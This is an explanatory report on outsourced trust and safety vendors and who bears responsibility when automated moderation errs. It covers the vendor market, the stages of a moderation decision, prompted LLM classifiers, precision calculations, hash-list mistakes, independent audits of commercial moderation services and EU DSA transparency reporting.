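# Outsourced trust and safety vendors and responsibility for automated enforcement errors

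## What trust and safety vendors do and who is affected when they err

Trust and safety is the work of setting and enforcing rules on what users and advertisers may do on an online service. It includes removing spam, scams, harassment and child sexual abuse material, closing accounts, checking advertisements, and hearing appeals. eBay was an early adopter of the phrase, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a handbook chapter from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. At eBay, "trust" meant users' trust in each other and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping them safe. Social networks, dating sites and app stores have since adopted the term.

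Outside firms, called vendors, do a large part of trust and safety work. Their customers are the platforms and advertisers that pay them for reviewers, software, ratings or advice. Users rarely learn that a vendor exists. Someone who loses a post, an account or advertising income through a vendor's mistake usually has no contract with the vendor and may never find out its name.

### Why platforms buy it in

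Cost and flexibility drove the early decisions to outsource moderation. In *It’s Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*, Barrett quotes Dave Willner, one of Facebook's first moderators, who called the move to outside reviewers "strictly a business ops decision". Barrett, a researcher on business and human rights at New York University, opposes outsourcing and filed an affidavit for the plaintiffs when moderators sued Facebook in Kenya. He also gives a cultural reason, which is that moderation makes news only when it fails and never gained much standing among engineers and marketers.

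Platforms also outsource moderation to cover more languages. For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Deloitte interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders and found that every platform in the study used outside vendors for content moderation. One large platform had three times as many outsourced staff as internal ones because it needed people who knew the languages and customs of many countries.

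Software follows a different pattern from labour. In the same interviews, five of the six large companies (83 percent) preferred to build their own tools, while 58 percent of small ones went to outside providers. The sample of large companies is tiny, but the direction is what one would expect, since a start-up has no engineers to spare for a moderation system. Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025), in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, make the same point about speed but note that a bought tool may fit the platform's rules badly, adds one more thing that can break, and can expose users' data. The leaders Deloitte interviewed worried most about the data.

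### What vendors sell, and to whom

Shulruff and colleagues sort vendors' services into identification, tooling and expertise, and *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Bernard, 2023) describes firms that sell each. Identification means reviewing content, by people or software, and deciding whether it breaks a rule. Hive, for example, sells classifiers, which are models that give content a score or label for a category such as nudity or hate speech. Tooling is the software around the decision: the queue in which moderators see reported posts, the screens on which policy staff write rules, and the dashboards and reports for managers. Cinder, which former Meta employees founded, sells such a system, which staff can reconfigure without an engineer. Expertise means advice, which the French firm Tremau gave to three of the EU's largest platforms in 2023, according to Bernard. Two of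 Tremau's leaders had worked on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for platforms on moderation, appeals and audits.

For questions of responsibility it helps to sort the suppliers again, by who pays them.

Outsourcing firms, known in the trade as business process outsourcers (BPOs), supply platforms with large numbers of human reviewers. Many also run customer service call centres. Platforms have traditionally paid them for reviewers' time. TaskUs is one such firm, and the consultancy Avasant, in *Transforming Trust and Safety Through AI-driven, Scalable, and Resilient Content Operations*, counts Accenture, Concentrix, Tech Mahindra and TP (formerly Teleperformance) among the leaders.

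Platforms also pay companies that sell classifiers and moderation software, such as Hive and Cinder, usually by subscription or per item checked. The software may score a photo without any vendor employee seeing it.

Advertisers and their agencies pay companies such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science to rate web pages and keep advertisements off certain ones. In the industry, "brand safety" means avoiding content that no mainstream advertiser would fund, and "brand suitability" means avoiding lawful content that a particular advertiser dislikes. When a page gets a bad rating, its publisher loses money, even though the publisher did not order the rating.

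Shared lists of known illegal material are closer to a public utility than to a commercial product. A platform computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of child abuse images that analysts have already identified. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, keeps one such list and gets much of its income from member companies' fees. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies fund, runs a similar database for terrorist material.

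These groups overlap. Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, sells platforms a product called Safer that combines AI classification with a full system for handling cases.

### From outsourced reviewers to language models

Almost no technology company had a team for this work before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Site owners deleted comments and blocked spammers by hand. As user numbers grew, the largest companies began to send review work to outsourcing firms. They could only send work they had first turned into written procedures, because a reviewer in another country has to apply a rule without asking its author. They outsourced the review of spam and pornography first. Shulruff and colleagues report that copyright violations and child sexual abuse material followed by the mid-2000s, and terrorism by the mid-2010s.

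Facebook started this fairly late. In 2010, Willner and about a dozen colleagues still worked from a one-page checklist. After the 2016 US election, in which Russian operatives used the big platforms to spread propaganda, hiring through contractors rose sharply, much of it in the Philippines, India and Ireland. According to Barrett, 15,000 people reviewed Facebook content in 2020, the vast majority of them employed by contractors. About 10,000 reviewed content for YouTube and other Google services, and 1,500 for Twitter.

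Start-ups selling automated detection appeared in the mid-2010s. Many of their founders had left the largest platforms, and they offered the rest of the industry systems similar to the ones those platforms already had. The business was hard because each customer wanted a classifier that matched its own rules and formats. Training one required a large set of labelled examples for every policy, which few customers could pay for. Platforms or later vendors bought most of the start-ups that survived.

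In the early 2020s, large language models made it possible for vendors to describe a rule to a general-purpose model in plain words and skip most of the retraining. The DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which arrived at about the same time, require platforms to keep records, report to regulators and offer ways to complain. A newer group of vendors sells whole systems that handle these duties as well as classification. Founders told Wright that the DSA had produced fewer customers than many people expected, since smaller platforms mostly wanted help with the paperwork. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman fear that platforms will buy compliance without addressing the harms, Tech Policy Press reported.

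Automation now handles most moderation by volume. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of the EU's public database of moderation decisions in which software made 97 percent of detections on major platforms and carried out more than half of removals with no human involved. These figures do not separate a platform's own software from a vendor's, and PwC sells advice to companies moving to automation. PwC still describes front-line moderation by large human teams as the main source of work, though some of the biggest buyers want to outsource less of it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta plans to cut its use of vendors in favour of its own AI.

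### How large the market is

Estimates of the sector's size differ widely, partly because they count different things, and most come from parties with an interest in its growth. GII Research, which sells market reports, values "content moderation solutions" at $13.3 billion in 2025 and $15.2 billion in 2026. Duco, a trust and safety consultancy, estimated the whole industry at about $25 billion in 2024, with third parties supplying more than half of the services. That figure appears in *A Recent Report Recommends Investing in Trust and Safety*, a blog post by LegitScript, a vendor that sells monitoring products. According to *Trust & Safety for Investors* (Bernard, 2024), Duco's work was paid for by a philanthropic fund that wanted to interest investors in the field and whose backers apparently include Google and the chat platform Discord. Duco counted 222 companies, of which only about 62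 seem to be software firms whose core business is trust and safety.

The UK government's *UK Safety Tech Sector* (2026) is more reliable because it draws on company accounts. It estimates that 145 firms operating in the UK earned £704 million in revenue in 2024, up 13 percent on the year before. It covers a different range of firms, including sellers of parental controls and age checks but not Microsoft or Amazon, which sell moderation tools among many other products. The consultancy Perspective Economics did the research for a department whose policy is to promote the sector.

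Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* needs the most careful reading, because Paladin invests in safety technology companies and the billion dollars in the title is money that investors put in during the year, not sales. More than $927 million of the $1.1 billion went to firms working on the safety and security of AI systems, which is mostly a different business from moderating posts. Paladin also counts 847 providers and just over 40,000 jobs worldwide. In 2023, an attendee at the field's annual conference gave Bernard a guess of 100,000 front-line moderators at outsourcing firms alone. Either Paladin's count leaves out many of these workers or one of the two numbers is very wrong.

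### The parties to an error

An invented case shows who is involved when a decision goes wrong. A woman who sells fishing tackle on an online marketplace uploads a photo of lead sinkers in a plastic tray. The marketplace sends every new photo to a vendor, whose classifier returns a score of 0.93 for "ammunition". The marketplace has set a threshold of 0.90 for that category, above which its software acts without human review, so the software closes her account. For its classifier, the vendor rents a general-purpose model from an AI company and supplies a written description of what ammunition looks like.

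The error affects the shop owner, but the vendor's customer is the marketplace, and another company makes the model the vendor uses. Any of the three companies may have caused the error. The model may be poor at telling small metal objects apart. The vendor may have written a loose description or never tested it on fishing tackle. The marketplace may have set the threshold too low, or closed an account when hiding one photo would have been enough. If the marketplace had sent doubtful cases to an outsourcing firm, a reviewer with a few seconds per photo might also have missed the mistake.

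Her case is an example of over-enforcement, which means acting against content or an account that broke no rule. Engineers call this a false positive. Under-enforcement, or a false negative, means failing to act against something that did break a rule, as when the same classifier passes a photo of real cartridges. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2017 that Facebook's moderators were making both mistakes with hate speech in political debates. Raising a given classifier's threshold spares more honest sellers but lets more cartridges through. Pressure on a vendor's staff can also change the balance between the two errors. A former moderator at an outsourcing firm in Dublin told Barrett that rising productivity targets generally led reviewers to leave up posts that violated the rules.

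The shop owner can appeal only to the marketplace. In this accountability gap, the affected party can reach only the vendor's customer, although the error may have originated with the vendor or further back. The marketplace may have only a category and a score. The vendor knows how it defined the category, but it won't learn that the decision about this photo was wrong unless the marketplace reports it. The model's maker is one step further removed. Shulruff and colleagues expect it to become harder to tell who is accountable as more firms share in each decision. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that outsourcing also cuts moderation off from the teams inside platforms that it most needs to work with.

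Other industries have the same structure. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026), a paper on data security, uses the term "transitive trust" for the position of customers who trust a visible company and thereby depend on suppliers that the company only partly sees and controls. Those customers at least chose the visible company's service, whereas a publisher whose page gets a bad rating from a brand-safety firm chose neither the firm nor the advertiser that relies on it.

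Holding the platform responsible for every enforcement error works if it can recognise a vendor's errors, can afford to change vendors, and loses something when it treats a user badly. The platform chooses the vendor, sets the threshold and takes the enforcement action, so bearing the whole blame would give it a reason to choose well. But in trust and safety, all three conditions are doubtful. Shulruff and colleagues warn that replacing a vendor can cost too much once its software runs appeals and reporting as well as detection. A marketplace with a million sellers is hardly affected by losing one. Even when it restores a seller's account, the classifier stays the same and can repeat the error on every other platform that uses it.

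The law has not clearly closed the gap either. The DSA places its duties on the platform, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, notes that the DSA does not cover outside services such as Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. The shop owner therefore has rights under the DSA only against the marketplace, even if the vendor made the mistake.

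## How an outsourced moderation decision is made

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual stages of moderation in *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?* Software compares a post with databases of known prohibited material, a classifier scores it, a person may review it, the platform acts, and the user can appeal. Platforms can skip some of these stages.

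The same photo of lead sinkers might instead be posted on a marketplace with two score thresholds for "ammunition". If the photo scores above 0.98, the marketplace's software closes the account automatically. If it scores between 0.90 and 0.98, the software sends it to an outsourcing firm for review.

### One photo, step by step

The marketplace first decides when to check listings and what to send the vendor, including whether to send the title with the photo. Checking before publication makes honest sellers wait, while checking afterwards means buyers may see an illegal listing. The ICO gives the example of a gaming forum that replaces users' names with reference numbers before passing content to the team that scans it. This protects privacy, but removing too much information makes moderation less accurate. Small grey lumps in a photo, for example, are much easier to identify if the vendor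 also sees the title "fishing weights".

The photo then goes through hash matching, which compares its digital fingerprint with lists of known illegal images. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) describes two main methods. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash encodes visual features and can also find altered ones. The organisation that keeps the list decides what goes on it. With perceptual hashes, someone must also choose how close a match has to be, and a loose setting will catch innocent images. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, assigns that choice to the platform. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which cover intimate images shared without consent, would have higher-risk platforms review the setting at least every six months and keep a written record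 of their reasons. Hash matching cannot find new material, as the industry group Tech Coalition notes in *Understanding CSAM detection*, so platforms also use classifiers.

The sinkers match nothing on any list, and the vendor's classifier gives them a score of 0.93 for "ammunition". The vendor chose the model, the definition of the category and any training examples. Its definition may not fit the marketplace's rule, since one customer bans only live cartridges and another bans anything that looks like a cartridge. The 0.93 score means a 93 percent chance of ammunition only if the vendor has calibrated its scores on photos like this marketplace's.

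The marketplace sets the thresholds, often with little information to base them on. *Lost in Moderation*, the audit of five commercial services, recommended that vendors give customers better guidance on this choice. A threshold can also go out of date when the vendor updates its model. A photo that used to score 0.89 may then score 0.93, even though the marketplace hasn't changed its settings.

With a score of 0.93, the photo joins a review queue. The marketplace decides which cases come first, and whoever built the review software decides what appears on the screen, including whether the reviewer sees the score. Shulruff and colleagues report that companies have long underinvested in these tools, which are often badly designed and fail repeatedly. Platforms must also decide how much content to send to human reviewers. For hash matches, Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of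 human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) tells them to consider how reliable the technology is, how serious the harm would be, how a mistake would affect the user, including through lost income, and how quickly they could reverse it. The same considerations make sense for content flagged by a classifier.

A reviewer at the outsourcing firm then opens the case. The marketplace typically writes the instructions, while the firm hires, trains and supervises the reviewer. The instructions may not mention fishing tackle, or the reviewer may be in a hurry and accept the flag. Some platforms are now automating this step. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online) cites a Financial Times report that language models have taken over half of Meta's human review requests. Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta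 employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so the models may reproduce the reviewers' habits, including the bad ones, after the reviewers' jobs are gone. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's own experts still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals against account closures.

In this case the reviewer confirms the flag and the marketplace closes the account. The marketplace alone chose that penalty, and a strike or a temporary block on posting would have harmed her much less. If she appeals, her case may go back to the same outsourcing firm, because platforms can hire outside firms to handle appeals too.

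### Trained classifiers and written policies

The classifier step works in two quite different ways, and the difference decides who controls the rule.

To build a traditional classifier, people label thousands of examples according to written guidelines. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The finished classifier doesn't contain the text of the rule, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. A marketplace that wants to start allowing dummy cartridges sold as key rings must therefore wait for the vendor to label new examples and retrain the classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music service Spotify, adds that relabelling old examples after a rule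 change is often impractical. Part of the old rule can therefore remain in the training data.

When a large language model moderates content, the developer supplies the policy as text each time the model runs. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general form, in which the input combines a task instruction, the policy and the content, and the model outputs a probability that the content violates the policy. The platform still has to choose a threshold for that probability.

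OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is built for this. Customers can download it, run it themselves and give it any policy they like. Mozilla.ai's documentation for one way of running it, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, shows how little machinery this takes: the customer's policy becomes the system message, which is the standing instruction that comes before the content, and the reply ends in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The marketplace could add a sentence saying that fishing weights are allowed even if they resemble shot, and the new rule would apply to the next listing. (This particular model handles only text, so for photos the marketplace would need another one.)

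Control over the working version of the rule therefore moves from the people who assemble the training data to whoever writes the prompt, who may still work for the vendor. In the tackle seller's case, the vendor wrote the description of ammunition, and the marketplace benefited from the new method only if it could read and edit that text. If the marketplace writes the rule, it also becomes responsible for any flaws in it.

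Writing the rule does not give the customer full control over how the model applies it. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policies in different wording and layouts, and tested it on 2,115 users' playlist requests labelled with the help of a music platform's moderators. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but led to different decisions on some requests. A platform that compared only the averages would miss that some users' posts had switched from allowed to forbidden. GPT-4o-mini is old by now, but *Case as Judge* (November 2026) still treats sensitivity to small changes of wording as a problem. It proposes comparing each post with a library of decided cases, so that a platform changes its policy by relabelling cases.

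Models process prompts in a hierarchy that ranks the developer's instructions above the customer's. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a customer who thinks it is writing hard rules is only adding one instruction to a set it does not control. The paper presents no experiment, so it does not show how often these instructions conflict in practice. A customer who rents a model over the internet also depends on the developer not to change it, while a downloaded copy stays the same until the customer replaces it.

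The older method is still used, partly because it can perform better. OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version scored 46.3 percent on a strict test, in which an answer counted only if the model applied every one of several policies correctly. Prompted models are also slower and cost more to run. For its own products, OpenAI often uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant and a reasoning model to judge it.

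### How many flags are right

The first stage in such a system can be wrong about most of the content it flags and still be useful, because most content breaks no rule.

Suppose users upload 10 million posts and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, break a particular rule. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest will flag 9,500 posts correctly and 49,950 incorrectly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is 9,500 out of 59,450, or about 16 percent.

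In general, if p is the prevalence (the share of all posts that break the rule), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The share of flagged posts that are actually harmful is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.004995), or 0.16. Most flags are wrong because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones, so wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of the harmless posts produces more flags than correctly flagging 95 percent of the harmful ones.

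A prevalence of 0.1 percent is realistic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent and adult nudity on Instagram at 0.09 to 0.11 percent in late 2025, although Meta normally measures prevalence as a share of views, not posts. If 1 percent of posts broke the rule, the same classifier would have a precision of about 66 percent. A vendor therefore can't give all its customers the same precision figure, even if the software performs identically for each of them. Each customer needs to know its own prevalence, which it can estimate by having people review a random sample of posts.

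Now suppose the platform sends all 59,450 flagged posts to reviewers who judge 90 percent of them correctly, both among posts that break the rule and among those that don't. The reviewers remove 8,550 posts that break the rule and 4,995 that don't. Review cuts wrongful removals by 90 percent, but 37 percent of all removals are still wrong. The reviewers also leave up 950 rule-breaking posts that the classifier had caught. With the 500 that the classifier missed, that leaves 1,450 of the original 10,000 rule-breaking posts up.

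Those 4,995 wrongful removals are 0.05 percent of the 10 million posts. Meta has reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The hypothetical platform could report the same, even though more than a third of its removals were wrong. Both percentages can be accurate, but a person whose post has just been removed needs to know the share of removals that are wrong.

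The calculation assumes that reviewers judge wrongly flagged posts as accurately as any other posts. This probably overstates their accuracy, because whatever made sinkers look like ammunition to the software may well mislead a person too. If reviewers get only 80 percent of the wrongly flagged posts right, they remove 9,990 of them, and more than half of all removals are wrong.

Deferring to automated flags does even more damage. If reviewers accept the flag half of the time and judge the post themselves the other half, with 90 percent accuracy, they remove about 27,500 harmless posts and 9,025 harmful ones, so three quarters of removals are wrong. If they always accept the flag, 84 percent of removals are wrong and the platform is paying for review that has no effect.

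Indirect evidence suggests that earlier judgments sway even experts. Rottier and colleagues had three evaluators working with the Dutch police classify 2,031 images and videos of possible child abuse. The evaluators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.670 when they worked blind and 0.893 when they could see earlier votes. Those votes came from colleagues, not software. Higher agreement is not necessarily a bad sign, since the evaluators found each other's votes helpful. But a second opinion adds less protection if the person giving it already knows the first.

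### Errors in a shared hash list

A classifier's errors are spread across many different posts. The classifier in the example wrongly flags one harmless post in 200, but a seller whose post it flags may have no trouble on another platform that uses a different model or a higher threshold. A wrong entry in a hash list affects almost nothing except one image, but every copy of that image will match on every platform that uses the list until someone deletes the entry.

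The outsourcing firm Concentrix (2024) audited the list of child abuse hashes kept by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Two moderators independently checked each of 538,922 images and videos against the definition in federal law. They found 59 exceptions, including two damaged videos that would not play, and the center removed all 59 within five business days. That is an excellent result, far better than any classifier in this section. The error rate is still hard to interpret because it is measured per entry, while the harm from a wrong entry depends on how many people post the file, which may be nobody if the image is obscure.

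A single mistaken decision about a popular image can affect a great many people. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest with officers beating a man on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of hashes for criminal organisations. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, reports that 210 of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon won. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and Meta's systems kept removing others that matched the bank. The high rate of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the image out of the bank. Meta did so only after the board took the case, and it barred the board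 from publishing the total number of removals. Meta later reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a tool that uses appeals to find patterns in such errors.

Meta owned that bank and could correct it. When several companies share a list, the platform that finds a mistake may have to ask someone else to fix it, and the other platforms may never hear about it. These lists have a wide reach. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the shared terrorism database, gained seven members in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, according to its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

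List keepers can guard against this by having several people check each item before adding it. Many in the field regard three reviewers as the standard for child abuse material, though Rottier and colleagues found that some organisations use two. In their experiment, a third reviewer exposed disagreement in 8 percent of cases. Under Ofcom's draft code, platforms should also review a post the first time it matches a hash that nobody has verified, and take reasonable steps to have wrong hashes removed from any database they use. The draft also distinguishes two faults that look the same to the user. When a perceptual match flags a harmless photo, the list entry may be wrong, or the entry may be correct and the matching too loose. The photo is evidence against the entry only if the two hashes match exactly.

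### Tracing one wrongful removal

The cartoon stayed down because of a series of errors. Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before the image entered the bank, so both presumably made the same mistake. Nobody acted on the alert. When the user appealed, Meta dropped the original reason and upheld the removal under its rule on incitement to violence, which was also a mistake. These errors all happened within one company's system, and an outside body with the power to ask questions was needed to establish them.

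For the tackle seller the possible causes lie with four companies, or five if the marketplace buys its review software from someone else.

| Possible cause | Who controls it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The description of ammunition covers any small metal object | Vendor | The prompt in force that day, and its results on harmless look-alikes |
| The model misapplies a clear description | AI company | The model version, and its output when given the same photo and prompt again |
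| An update raised the scores | AI company or vendor | Dated changes, and scores for a fixed set of test photos before and after |
| The threshold is too low | Marketplace | Past thresholds, and the share of flags that proved right at each |
| The reviewer could not see the listing's title | Marketplace or maker of the review software | A copy of what the screen displayed |
| The reviewer misjudged the photo or simply accepted the flag | Outsourcing firm | Time spent, the instructions in force, and a second review without the flag |
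| The penalty was too harsh | Marketplace | The penalty rule and the seller's earlier strikes |

Several of these may be true at once. A looser description may have raised the score from 0.85 to 0.93, and a hurried reviewer may then have accepted the flag. Correcting either fault would have saved the account, so the vendor and the outsourcing firm can each blame the other and be partly right. Palla and colleagues warn that with prompted models even the first two rows are hard to separate, because an error may come from the prompt's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. They suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

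An investigator with such a log and the old model version could rerun the photo with the earlier prompt, then with the earlier model, then with the photo's title, changing one thing at a time. The model's written explanation is less reliable than these tests. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include policy language that isn't in the policy it was given. Software bugs can also cause errors unrelated to the rule or the reviewer. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

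To use these records, an investigator must be able to tell which entries concern the same photo. The vendor may have logged a request number, the outsourcing firm a ticket number and the marketplace a listing number. Unless the marketplace passes one case number to every company in the chain, nobody can reconstruct the decision, even if each company has complete records of its own step.

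## How often vendors, classifiers and in-house AI get it wrong

Researchers can test a commercial classifier by sending it posts that people have already labelled and counting its errors. They can't do this with an outsourcing firm's reviewers or a platform's in-house model. The public therefore knows more about the errors of commercial classifiers than about those of human reviewers or the in-house AI that is starting to replace them.

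### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* reports the most detailed independent test, in which David Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five services. They tested one service each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

The researchers used four collections of English-language posts. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, and the hatred in both is mostly open. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on hatred expressed indirectly, through stereotypes and jokes. ToxiGen does the same, but a language model wrote part of it. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless posts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful posts it missed.

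| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
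| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless posts in three of the four collections. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost no harmless posts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Error rates vary as much between collections as between services, so no service has a single error rate that a customer could look up before buying.

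About half of the posts in these collections are hateful, a far higher share than on a normal platform. Amazon's result on Civil Comments is the best in the table. But with the same error rates on a forum where 1 percent of posts were hateful, about 89 percent of Amazon's flags would be wrong.

Some of the misses have more to do with the threshold than with the model. The researchers also calculated each service's AUC, the chance that it scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it ranked the posts fairly well and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Most services left customers to work this out themselves. Only Perspective's documentation gave real guidance on choosing a threshold, and Google's documentation disclaimed responsibility for how businesses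 used its scores.

Results also depended on whom a post was about. ToxiGen has 400 test sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. For posts about disabled people, the Google service's AUC on ToxiGen was 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Microsoft's service scored 49 percent for posts about LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's scored between 82 and 93 percent for every group.

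To find the cause, the researchers changed only the word for a group in each sentence. "Being Jewish is fun" got an average toxicity score of 0.40 across the services, while "Being Christian is fun" got 0.36. Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised scores by much more, 0.24 on average. The services had apparently learned to treat the names of often-attacked groups as signs of an attack. This also explains many of the misses, since a hateful post that never names its target lacks that sign. The title of a 2025 audit of hate-speech moderation on the streaming site Twitch, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, describes the same two faults.

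Some of the errors in the table are uncertain. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 of the wrong answers. Depending on the service, they thought that 2 to 13 percent of the supposed false positives really were hateful, and they were unsure about another 9 to 17 percent. The paper's figures for OpenAI on ToxiGen also seem to contain a mistake. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, the two error rates imply that the service was right 80.6 percent of the time, but the paper gives its accuracy as 70.3 percent. If the accuracy figure is correct, the service may have missed about 54 percent of the hateful posts, not 33 percent.

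The tests ran from March to August 2024, and at least three of the five products are now out of date. OpenAI released a new moderation model, built on GPT-4o, the month after the tests ended. Microsoft has deprecated Content Moderator in favor of its successor, Azure AI Content Safety. Jigsaw is closing Perspective, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from the closure for people who build measurement tools that others depend on. Newer models may well handle indirect hatred better, but customers would need new tests to find out.

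### Vendors' own test results

Without an outside test, a customer has to rely on the vendor's. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 97 to 99 percent for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues also got 97 percent on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but only 70 to 83 percent on the other three datasets they tested. Jigsaw's figure greatly overstated Perspective's performance on posts unlike those in its own dataset.

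Smaller vendors may publish even less. *SITO* (2026) is an audit of Tuteliq, a service that screens messages for fraud and dangers to children, in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). Tuteliq's published description covers a different version of the model from the one audited. The vendor had tested the described version mostly on examples written under the same direction as its training data, and it stated that nobody had measured how often the model flags harmless text. ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the audit. The auditors describe independent evidence on commercial safety services as scarce, especially outside English.

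### Human reviewers

The best-known accuracy figure for human reviewers is old. In his 2020 report for NYU's Stern School of Business, Barrett noted that Facebook's reviewers checked about three million items a day. Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2018 that they got more than one in ten wrong, and Barrett combined the two figures to get at least 300,000 mistakes a day.

Zuckerberg's figure of one in ten did not distinguish contractors' reviewers from Facebook's own staff, or wrongful removals from posts wrongly left up. Most posts reach a reviewer because software or a user has already flagged them, so the figure is an error rate for harder cases. It can't be compared directly with the error rate of a classifier that scans every post.

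According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), platforms usually have experts re-examine a random sample of enforcement decisions and report the share that the experts agree with as precision. The sample excludes posts that reviewers left alone, so this method can't detect under-enforcement. A vendor whose reviewers removed only the most obvious violations would get an excellent precision score.

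Meta has recently compared its AI with human reviewers, as described below, but it reported only the difference between the two. Public evidence on the accuracy of outsourced review has therefore hardly improved since 2018, even though platforms have been deciding since then how much of it to replace.

### What platforms report under EU law

The DSA should have filled this gap. Article 15 requires platforms to publish moderation reports that include, in the European Commission's words, "the accuracy and rate of error of their automated content moderation systems". Each company used its own format in the early reports. Since July 2025 they have had to collect data for a common template, and the largest platforms published their first reports in it in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*,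 these platforms now report twice a year, with figures for January to June due by the end of August.

The template includes accuracy, precision and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches) for each service and language. Accuracy alone would mean little, because if one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9 percent accurate. Precision and recall show how often the system flags acceptable posts and how often it misses violations, provided the company has measured them on a fair sample.

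Companies must also report how many moderators they have, and the template lists internal and external ones separately. These counts show how many of a platform's reviewers work for vendors, but not whether those reviewers make more mistakes than the platform's employees. The error rates also don't separate classifiers bought from vendors from those built in-house.

Denmark's government centre for social media, tech and democracy (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati) studied eight social networks' first reports using the new template. Its report, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), concludes that errors, gaps and inconsistencies still prevent real transparency. Snapchat put 91 percent of its moderation decisions in an "other" category, Facebook 70 percent and Instagram 49 percent. Together, the eight networks put about 240 million decisions in that category. After Snapchat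 changed how it counted to fit the template, the number of reports it had received about sexual exploitation of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100.

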